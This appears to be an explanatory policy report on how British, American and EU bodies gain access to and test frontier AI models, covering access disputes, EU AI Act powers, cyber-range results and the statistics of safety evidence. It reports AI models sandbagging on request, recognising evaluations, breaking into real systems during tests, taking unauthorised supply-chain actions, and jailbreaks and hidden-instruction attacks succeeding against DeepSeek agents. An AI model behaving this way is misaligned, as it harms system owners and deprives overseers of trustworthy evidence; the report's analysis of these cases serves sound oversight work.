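| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | Probably |

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position after lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The institute did not have Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, so if it got access only after the reversal, it waited at least 40 days for that model.

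The US reversal allowed companies to share models with Britain but did not require them to. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), developers could give Britain early access without "running afoul" of the administration. The White House and both companies had not yet commented.

There is some evidence that testing resumed. Anthropic's November safety report on its next model, reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), has a section on the UK institute's tests. On 1 December the institute's cyber team published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The team ran both models with their cyber safeguards off, which an ordinary customer could not do, so OpenAI must have cooperated. The summary does not specify whether the team tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

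The White House's stated reason was that it wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The concern is reasonable for a model that can find unknown software flaws, since every extra user is another possible source of leaks. But the UK institute is a small team in an allied government, and it had already tested Mythos 5. It might also find problems that the American reviewers miss. If the US review takes the full 30 days that the June executive order allows and the British tests start afterwards, the company has to delay its release or leave the institute with little time. American officials could avoid this by letting both governments test at the same time.

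### Who does the testing in the European Union?

The European Commission set up the EU AI Office in January 2024 within DG CONNECT, its department for digital policy. The Commission legally holds the powers over AI companies and uses them through the Office. National regulators in the 27 member states enforce much of the rest of the AI Act, but Article 88 gives the Commission sole responsibility for general-purpose models.

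The Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, which makes it look larger than the UK institute, but many of them work on research funding, robotics or helping European firms adopt AI. One of its units deals with the safety of advanced models. The Commission's administrative budget and the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, pay for all of these activities, so the Office's budget is hard to compare with the roughly £60 million a year that Britain spends on its institute.

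Outside experts make up for some of the shortage of testers. Article 68 of the Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent members. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Office a "qualified alert", which gives the Commission a reason to investigate.

The Office also hires evaluators, and in 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million. The contracts covered testing for risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation and wider risks to society, as well as software for testing AI agents. They add useful capacity, but €9 million would fund the UK institute for less than two months.

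### What the AI Act lets the Commission do

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. Under Article 51, the Commission presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. A common estimate of training computation is

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

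A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would take about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, or three times the threshold. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model does not belong in the group, and the Commission can add models that fall below the threshold.

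Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. If the Commission doubts that a company is doing this, it has four main powers:

1. **Information.** Under Article 91 it can request the documents that the Act requires and any further information it needs to check compliance.
2. **Evaluation.** Under Article 92 it can test a model if the information is not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through the company's interface or by other technical means, including access to source code, and it can appoint outside experts to do the work.
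3. **Measures.** Under Article 93 it can require a company to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. **Fines.** Under Article 101 it can fine a company for breaking the rules, giving misleading information, refusing access or ignoring a required measure.

The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, the limit would be €15 million, or 7.5% of turnover. Companies can challenge fines in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase them.

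The duties on developers took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The enforcement powers are four months old, which is too new to judge how well they work against a company that resists.

The Act does not generally apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and companies do not need the Commission's approval to release one. So the Office may know months in advance that a large model is coming but have no general right to test it before the public can use it.

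Mythos 5.1 shows how hard it could be to decide whether a model is on the European market. Anthropic first offered it only to American organisations, so the company might have argued that Mythos was not on sale in Europe. But Fable 5.1, which was generally available, was the same model with stronger safeguards. The Commission could have replied that the model was already on sale and asked to test it with the filters off, a demand the UK institute could not have made.

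### What the Code of Practice adds

The AI Act describes companies' duties in broad terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives much more detail. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, researchers and campaign groups. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

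Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the code. A company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies, while a company that does not sign has to convince the Commission in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral all signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

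The safety chapter fills part of the gap before release by requiring signatories to write a report on each new model. The report must explain which risks the company examined, how it tested for them and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office should normally receive this report by the time the model goes on the market. After a serious incident, the company has between two and 15 days to send a first report, depending on the harm.

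Signatories must test models themselves and also bring in independent evaluators. A company can skip outside testing only if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched properly and cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is understandable while there are so few good testers, but it means that a shortage of testers weakens the rule. The company also normally chooses the evaluator, so outside testing is not a substitute for a test by the Office itself.

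The code is partly a stopgap, because the Act expects harmonised standards to follow. These will have more legal force, since a company that meets a standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

| | UK institute | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Agreements | Agreements | AI Act |
| Testing before release | If the company agrees | If the company agrees | No general right |
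| If a company refuses | No penalty | No penalty under the agreements | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| If a test goes badly | Can warn the company and ministers | Can warn the company and other agencies | Can require changes or withdrawal |

### Would compulsion make testing better?

The main argument for requiring access is that voluntary access is least reliable when governments need it most. A company has little to lose by sharing a model it expects to do well. It has more reason to refuse if it is late with a release, worried about the results or under pressure from another government. A legal duty also protects careful companies, because their rivals cannot save time by skipping the tests.

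The usual objection to mandatory testing is that companies would become less open. Under a voluntary agreement, an engineer can call a tester about an odd result before anyone knows what it means. If the tester can also fine the company, a lawyer may want to check every message first. Anthropic gave government researchers early safeguards and unfinished models, though no law required it to. It might have been slower to share them if the researchers could have used their findings to punish it.

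This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The EU's powers are too new to show whether companies share less with a regulator, and the British experience shows only that some companies were open while relations were good. Governments can also combine compulsory and voluntary access. Banks, for example, have to open their books to supervisors and still talk to them informally. A law could set a minimum, such as three weeks with a version of the model that has its filters off, and leave companies free to offer more. Testing and enforcement could also stay in separate bodies, although the testers would have to report a serious danger.

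If British law had required Anthropic to give Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute, the company would have had a good reason to refuse the White House's request in September 2026, or at least to ask for a compromise. It could have told American officials that complying would break British law. There is no public evidence that the request itself had legal force.

It would have helped less against a formal order, such as the Commerce Department's directive in June. A company facing both an American export ban and a British or European demand for access would probably obey the American government and stop selling the model abroad. The EU has more leverage than Britain because a company would lose a much larger market, but the EU would also have trouble testing a model that the United States had refused to export.

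Governments also need staff who can use their legal powers. The Commission can demand a company's source code, but that is little use without engineers who understand it. The UK institute has such engineers but no power to demand anything. Britain could probably pass a law faster than the Commission could build a comparable team. This is a good reason for Britain to legislate, and for the EU to spend more on testers before it asks for wider powers.

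### Where British legislation stands

Ministers have been promising a law since 2024. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new Labour government's plans, mentioned legislation for developers of the most powerful models. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he wanted to make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. Two years later neither had happened, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri pointed out that the government would still need legislation to compel companies to share models.

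Neither of the two other bills that have drawn attention seems designed to solve the access problem. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026, based on a draft by the campaign group ControlAI. According to Business Matters, it would ban the development of superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) in Britain and require the government to monitor and restrict possible precursors. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's support.

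The second is the government's own Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In October, Butcher reported that Narayan planned to amend it to tighten the rules on reporting AI-related security breaches for companies that run critical national infrastructure, such as power or water networks. The government would learn more about past attacks, but the change would not give the institute any models to test.

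Narayan also planned to argue in a speech on 12 October that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek common international safety standards. An international agreement could make it harder for one government to block another's tests. But it would probably need American support, and President Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves. Britain could pass its own law on access without waiting for such an agreement.

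## What have the institutes' tests found?

The institutes' best-supported finding is that AI models have become much better at hacking. On 1 December 2026, the UK institute reported that an OpenAI model had taken over a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, with no human help. The institute has also found that the best open-weight models can hack about as well as the best closed models did four to seven months earlier. The US centre's public reports mostly compare Chinese models with American ones, and the Chinese models usually perform worse. Both bodies have published much less about biological weapons, where detailed results are riskier to share.

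### The first two years of British results

In November and December 2024, the British AI Safety Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart published the results of their joint pre-release tests of two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Such reports were unusual, since the British institute shared its results mainly with government and the companies for its first two years, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

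AISI's first overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), mainly examined how quickly frontier models were improving. In early 2024, models completed about a tenth of the hacking tasks suited to someone with one to three years' experience. By late 2025, they completed about half. In 2025, AISI also tested the first model that could finish tasks meant for people with more than ten years' experience.

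Safeguards had also improved. For some kinds of harmful request, experts needed about 40 times as much effort to get past the safeguards of one model as those of another released six months earlier. The testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried.

*Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), by the law firm CMS, highlights another finding, that models can sometimes do badly on purpose when prompted to. A model that did this in a safety test would look less dangerous than it is. The finding is a reason to check for the problem, but it doesn't show that past results were distorted, because a model that underperforms on request may never do so unprompted.

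AISI's Trends Report estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026, AISI had found that the doubling was getting faster and that the newest models were ahead of its earlier trends.

### Zero Energy: a network with no planted way in

The Last Ones, the 32-step cyber range described earlier, contains a route that its designers planted. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to follow that route to the end. Real companies do not deliberately leave a way in, so AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive research.

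The American security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The network had many standard defences and no planted weaknesses, so a model could succeed only by finding a way through that the designers had not intended. AISI gave the models the single objective of gaining administrator control of the company's research computers, with no hints about how to do it.

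AISI tested three OpenAI models and published the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The times and costs below come from the institute's technical report, as quoted in Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
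| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated equipment fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

AISI took five months to build the range, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours. Some news reports said that the model had done in five hours what took people five months. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, this compares building a test with passing it. A fair comparison would need human experts to attack the same network.

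GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs do not prove that it always succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would do the same about one time in 20. More importantly, all the runs were on the same network, Zero Energy. They show that the model can beat that network reliably, but they are weak evidence of how many others it could beat.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so the 50-million-token limit in some of AISI's earlier cyber tests would have stopped at least half of the runs before they succeeded.

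AISI was struck that both Astra models formed theories about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen a model do this in its earlier ranges, where a model could make a lot of progress with established techniques.

### How much does Zero Energy say about real companies?

AISI reported that an error in the setup gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. The models had no passwords, but they started in roughly the position of an attacker who already has some access to the network. The test is therefore better evidence that they can move through a protected network than that they can break into one from outside. AISI plans to test starting from inside and from outside separately in the next version.

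The network also had automated protection but no security team to notice an attack and respond. This may be the biggest difference from a well-run company. A typical successful run lasted 15 hours, which would give a good team time to notice something unusual. AISI's simulation was closer to a small firm with nobody on duty at night.

Other differences make the result harder to interpret. AISI had to turn off one set of Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud services or real staff. An attacker on a real corporate network would have more systems to search, but also more mistakes to exploit.

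OpenAI's usual cyber safeguards were off, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same help. But a human expert working with the model might do better than the model did alone, which AISI did not measure. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", which is a reasonable description of the models' underlying ability but not of what the public can do with them.

The NCSC responded in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models had changed the risk for all organisations. That seems sound despite the flaws in Zero Energy, which may overstate the models' chances against a defended company. A year earlier, AISI was reporting that models could do about half of the apprentice-level tasks, and they have improved enough since then that companies have reason to check their defences again.

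### How quickly do open-weight models catch up?

Developers cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so defenders want to know how long open-weight models take to match the hacking skills of closed models.

AISI tried to measure this delay in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. For each, it looked for an older closed model with about the same score and counted the months between the two release dates.

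The institute used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could solve to ones for experts with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second was The Last Ones, which each model ran ten times with a limit of 100 million tokens per run.

| Open-weight model | Closest closed model on short tasks | Closest closed model on The Last Ones |
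|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI put the overall gap at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. The newer range is for GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models. DeepSeek V4-Pro was more than 7 months behind on The Last Ones.

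The short tasks are the better evidence, because there are many of them and GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty. The open models also matched the same closed models when AISI raised its low limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks, which suggests that the low limit did not distort the comparison. Only eight of the 70 short tasks were at expert level, so the result is weaker evidence about the most dangerous skills. AISI also made little effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the real gap may be slightly smaller.

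The study measured the gap using past results, so it could not show how long open models would take to match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Early evidence came within weeks of the study, when the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, about three months after Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 succeeded in only one of ten runs, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven.

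Open models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run. The extra attempts would help if the model succeeds occasionally, but not if it gets stuck at the same step every time.

### What the US centre found about DeepSeek and Kimi

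The US centre has used some of the same methods, but mainly to compare models from different countries. In 2025 it evaluated three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were also about 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had hidden in the material they were working with.

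The next major report covered Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI, as the centre was then called, compared it with DeepSeek's models and three American ones: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved on six of the eight benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
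|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

The centre concluded that Kimi was the most capable Chinese model at its release but behind the leading American ones. The gap is clear in hacking and programming. In science and mathematics, Kimi was close to GPT-5 or ahead of it on some tests, and it beat Opus 4 on all three tests shown here.

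The centre also measured censorship by asking political questions in four languages and counting how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points each model's answers matched. Kimi's answers matched about 26% of the talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. An American company that used the model only in English could easily miss the problem.

In July 2026 the US centre (CAISI) and the UK institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 that covered only hacking (CAISI, 2026). The White House had told CAISI a month earlier to stop issuing such reports. The assessment appeared a week after Moonshot released the model and a few days before the company planned to make the weights public.

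On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, a public test that uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did in about 20 of the 41 tasks.

To compare models that had taken different tests, the institutes put them on a common scale. They used an approach inspired by item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able each candidate is and how hard each question is at the same time. On their scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten:

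odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has even odds of success. A model 400 points stronger has odds of ten to one, so it succeeds about 91% of the time. The method works best when each model has tried many tasks. The institutes could estimate Kimi K3's ability only from its ExploitBench results, so they gave it a wider margin of error than the other models.

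Moonshot's safeguards never stopped Kimi K3 from attempting an attack. This probably matters more to most defenders than the exact gap between Kimi K3 and the American models.

### Were the American reports measurement or trade policy?

The centre was following the administration's instructions to assess rival countries' AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicised its assessment of Kimi K3 as evidence that the United States still led the world in AI.

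Some of the content also looks more useful for trade policy than for safety. The Kimi K2 report found that the model had a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek R1 and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. Comparing its downloads with an American rival's mainly shows who is winning customers, although downloads can matter for safety because a dangerous model does more harm if many people use it.

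The centre's wording sometimes had the same slant. It described Kimi K2 Thinking as "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1 and singled out hacking and mathematics. The two models tied on Cybench, but Kimi's score on CVE-Bench was almost 14 points higher.

The measurements themselves are more credible. Both Kimi reports relied largely on benchmarks that outsiders can run, and anyone can download Kimi K2 Thinking and check the centre's scores. The centre also published figures unfavourable to American companies. OpenAI's gpt-oss, the main American open-weight model in the comparison, scored lower than Kimi K2 Thinking on seven of the eight benchmarks.

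The institutes also made the Kimi K3 comparison fairer by turning off the American models' safeguards, so they compared what the models could do rather than how often they refused. The UK institute, which helped run the tests, also found in separate work that two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were behind the frontier.

So the scores are fairly trustworthy, but they are a poor guide to which country's models are safer. To show that, the centre would have to publish American models' results on the same tests of safeguards, hidden instructions and political bias, and the bias tests would have to cover each government's favoured talking points. Its reports contain part of this comparison, but because the centre chose Chinese models as the subjects, their failures made the headlines.

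### Can a chatbot change people's political views?

The UK institute's largest published study of people, which appeared in *Science* in December 2025, was about persuasion. Researchers asked almost 77,000 people in Britain to discuss politics with an AI model. The conversations covered 707 issues and used 19 models. The researchers asked people for their views and compared the answers of those who had talked to a persuasive model with those of a control group.

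The models changed people's views, and how developers trained and instructed them mattered more than their size. Extra training in persuasion increased a model's effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. A 51% increase would, for example, raise a 10-point shift on a 100-point opinion scale to about 15 points. Tailoring the arguments to each person made much less difference.

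The most persuasive models filled their answers with factual claims. The researchers checked more than 466,000 of these claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This is worrying because a campaign could make a model more persuasive and spread more false information without intending to.

The study's size and control group make it strong evidence about what happens in a conversation, but it is weaker evidence about elections. The participants had agreed to talk about politics with an AI model, whereas many voters would close the window after the first message. Voters would also hear from rival campaigns, friends and newspapers. The study also measured stated beliefs rather than votes.

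The finding about training is probably the most useful for AI policy. A small group can give an open-weight model extra training, and neither institute would necessarily know, so governments can't track persuasive models just by watching the few companies that build the largest ones.

### What have companies changed after a test?

The best public example of a test that led to a fix before release comes from Anthropic's work with British and American government researchers, which the company described in September 2025. The researchers found a way to disguise harmful conversations so that Anthropic's early filters missed them. Anthropic says it then redesigned that part of the system instead of just blocking that one attack.

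This is what testing before release is supposed to achieve. The company could change the design while that was still easy, and the fix covered attacks that the testers had not tried. But Anthropic's account does not give success rates from before and after the fix, so outsiders cannot tell how much safer the new filters were.

It is less clear whether AISI's testing affected how OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told the Guardian that AISI had tested a version of the model before its November release, and that the company had then launched it with tighter safeguards on risky cybersecurity requests. OpenAI also required extra checks on people who wanted broader access. It has not said that AISI's findings caused the change.

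OpenAI had its own reason to be careful, because it had rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety rules. One criterion for that level is that a model can plan and carry out a new attack on a well-protected target by itself. AISI's results supported the rating. Outside support is valuable even if it changes nothing, because people inside a company then find it harder to argue that its own testers were too cautious.

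After the July incident in which AI agents attacked real people and organisations, Anthropic ran its own simulations, in which its next model took fewer severely harmful actions. It is also unclear how much of this improvement came from the institute's discovery. To measure the value of their work, the institutes could report how often an attack succeeded before and after each repair, without publishing the attack itself.

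### Which risks do the published tests cover?

The *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the UK institute's main testing areas as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence. The amount of public evidence varies widely across these areas.

| Risk | Public evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking by a model alone | Strong: hundreds of task attempts and several ranges | Networks with active defenders |
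| Hacking by people with a model's help | Thin | Trials with novices and experts |
| Weak safeguards | Fairly strong, though testers keep the methods secret | Success rates before and after repairs |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Thin compared with the amount of testing | Detailed results for named models |
| Loss of human control | Growing, mostly from simulations | How often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use |
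| Political persuasion | One very large study and some smaller work | Effects in real campaigns |
| Fraud and other crime | Thin | Effects on real victims |
| Discrimination | Almost none | Most of the subject |

The tests cover hacking best, partly because it is the easiest of these risks to measure. A computer can check whether a model has taken over another computer, and the test can be realistic without hurting anyone. The number of hacking reports therefore does not show that hacking is the greatest danger.

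Testing AI models for biological risks and publishing the results is difficult, because laboratory trials are slow and a weapon-maker could learn from a detailed report which model to use and for which step. AISI has recently published work on narrower questions. In October 2026 it tested whether removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight AI models of proteins makes them safer. The removal worked well at first, but further training could undo some of the protection. AISI also tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild biological tools from published papers, because restricting access to a tool achieves little if people can easily recreate it.

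Tests for loss of control have become more concrete. The institute has studied whether models can copy themselves, sabotage safety research or hide their abilities. In September 2026 it found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised action against the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. These tests can show that a model is capable of such behaviour, but not how often it would occur in an office or a bank.

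The institutes' tests cover discrimination only thinly because of policy choices. The UK institute dropped bias from its remit in 2025, and the US centre's published work on political bias has focused on Chinese censorship. Neither institution based its choice on evidence that American or British models treat everyone fairly.

The most awkward gap concerns open-weight models and biological weapons. Both Kimi reports include tests of hacking, but neither includes a test of whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. The institutes don't need permission to run such tests and may have done so in secret, but hospitals and laboratories cannot use unpublished results to prepare for the risk.

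## Can an institute verify a company's claim that a model is safe?

An institute can often disprove a company's claim that a model is safe, but can rarely prove it. One working attack disproves a claim that safeguards stop all misuse, while a hundred failed attacks may show only that the testers did not think of one that works. Institutes can check some claims about what a model is unable to do, but nobody yet has a reliable way to check that a highly capable model will behave as intended.

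In a September 2026 letter published by the House of Commons, Chi Onwurah asked the AI minister how confident the government was that developers were testing their models well enough before release. How confident it can be depends on what the developer is claiming.

### What a company might mean by "safe"

By calling a model safe, a company might mean that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that its safeguards stop people from misusing that ability, or that the model will not act against the intentions of its users or developer. The table uses hacking as an example.

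| Claim | What it means for hacking | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | It cannot take over a company's network, even when experts help it | Repeated failure on hard, realistic tasks after good elicitation, and trials in which people do no better with the model |
| Safeguards stop misuse | It could take over a network, but criminals cannot get it to | Long attempts by skilled attackers to beat the safeguards, and records of what the filters caught and missed |
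| The model will not act against people's intentions | It could take over a network, but will not do so unless an authorised person asks | Its behaviour in realistic situations and in real use, and studies of its training and internal activity |

Claims about ability are the easiest to check, because testers can tell the model to do its best and help it, but it is difficult to find tasks that are hard enough. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on its ability. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed, and METR could not set a limit. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement partly on trends in earlier models and a little information from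 Anthropic.

A claim that a model is unable to do something can also stop being true. After the Zero Energy results, OpenAI could hardly argue that its best model was unable to hack a protected network, so it has to rely more on safeguards.

To check safeguards, testers have to look at the whole service, including the filters, the identity checks and the staff who respond to alerts. The UK institute's testers have found a way past every system they tried, so a company can reasonably claim only that its safeguards make misuse slow, expensive or easy to spot.

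Testers cannot tell in a week whether a company will keep its safeguards working for a year. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that for eleven months it had failed to notice a gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. The gap affected protection against known chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic had to revise its risk rating, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists.

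Claims about how a model will behave when nobody has told it to do harm are the hardest to check. A tester can measure hacking skill by asking the model to hack something, but cannot learn much by asking whether it would deceive its developer, and a staged opportunity to deceive may not resemble a real one. The behaviour might appear only once in many thousands of tasks, or only when the model has more power than any tester would give it.

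Even after a model has done something harmful, people can disagree about the cause. In 2026 Anthropic found four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cyber tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. According to a critic's list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company told Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of that error, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from that explanation.

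Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames both the security failure and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had the full records and had trained the models itself. An institute with a few days of access would find it much harder to decide between these explanations.

### What do 100 clean tests prove?

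Suppose an institute gives a model 100 opportunities to misbehave, and it never does. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 trials without a failure, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3%.

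| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million similar uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or zero, but the test cannot show that. Three million runs would cost about $30 million at the $10 average the UK institute paid for some of its cyber runs. That is three times what Congress allows the US centre each year.

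The formula assumes independent trials, so near-repeats add little here too. If the 100 trials cover only five situations, and the model always handles a given situation the same way, the exact upper bound is 45%. The formula also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the upper bound after 100 trials with no observed failures doubles to 6%.

Anthropic's search for past incidents shows how easily a company can miss one. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first scan, of about 141,000 records of test runs, found three of the four incidents eventually found. Anthropic came across the fourth in August, while collecting records to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents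 and no others as serious.

This search is much better than the first one, but it could still be missing about half of all incidents even though it found all four known ones. A method with a 50% chance of spotting each incident would find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic could test the search more rigorously by hiding a few hundred made-up incidents among the records and counting how many Claude finds. An outside reviewer could do the same, ideally with a model from another company.

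The choice of records also changes the apparent failure rate. Three incidents in 141,000 records is about one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The second rate is some 2,500 times lower, but the larger collection includes many records from work in which a break-in was unlikely or impossible. An institute that checks a claimed failure rate therefore has to ask how often the model had a chance to fail.

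### Why real use differs from the test

The 3/n bound applies only to uses that resemble the trials. Real users give models longer jobs, stranger instructions and access to systems that no tester thought of. Developers also update models and connect them to new tools after release.

Criminals make the difference larger because they search for requests that work and share them, rather than choosing requests at random. If one wording in a million gets past a filter, the low average failure rate offers little protection once somebody has posted that wording online. Testers of safeguards therefore report how much effort experts needed to get past the filter as well as how often it failed.

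A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Researchers have seen models write in their reasoning that a situation looks artificial or is probably an evaluation. Leading models have also done better than chance at telling records of tests from records of ordinary use. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence that the model is safe, though it does not prove that the model will behave differently in real use.

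In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. Its main objection was that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken the alignment tests. The same problem came up after Mythos 5 attacked real people's systems during a British test in July. Newer models behaved better in later tests, but the UK institute and Anthropic disagreed about whether this was due to better training or to the models recognising the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

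The disagreement greatly affects what the tests prove. Suppose a model recognises 90 of 100 tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other ten provide evidence of how it behaves when it treats a situation as real. If it behaves well in all ten, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in such situations is about 26%, instead of the 3% that 100 unrecognised tests would give. Testers rarely know how many tests the model recognised.

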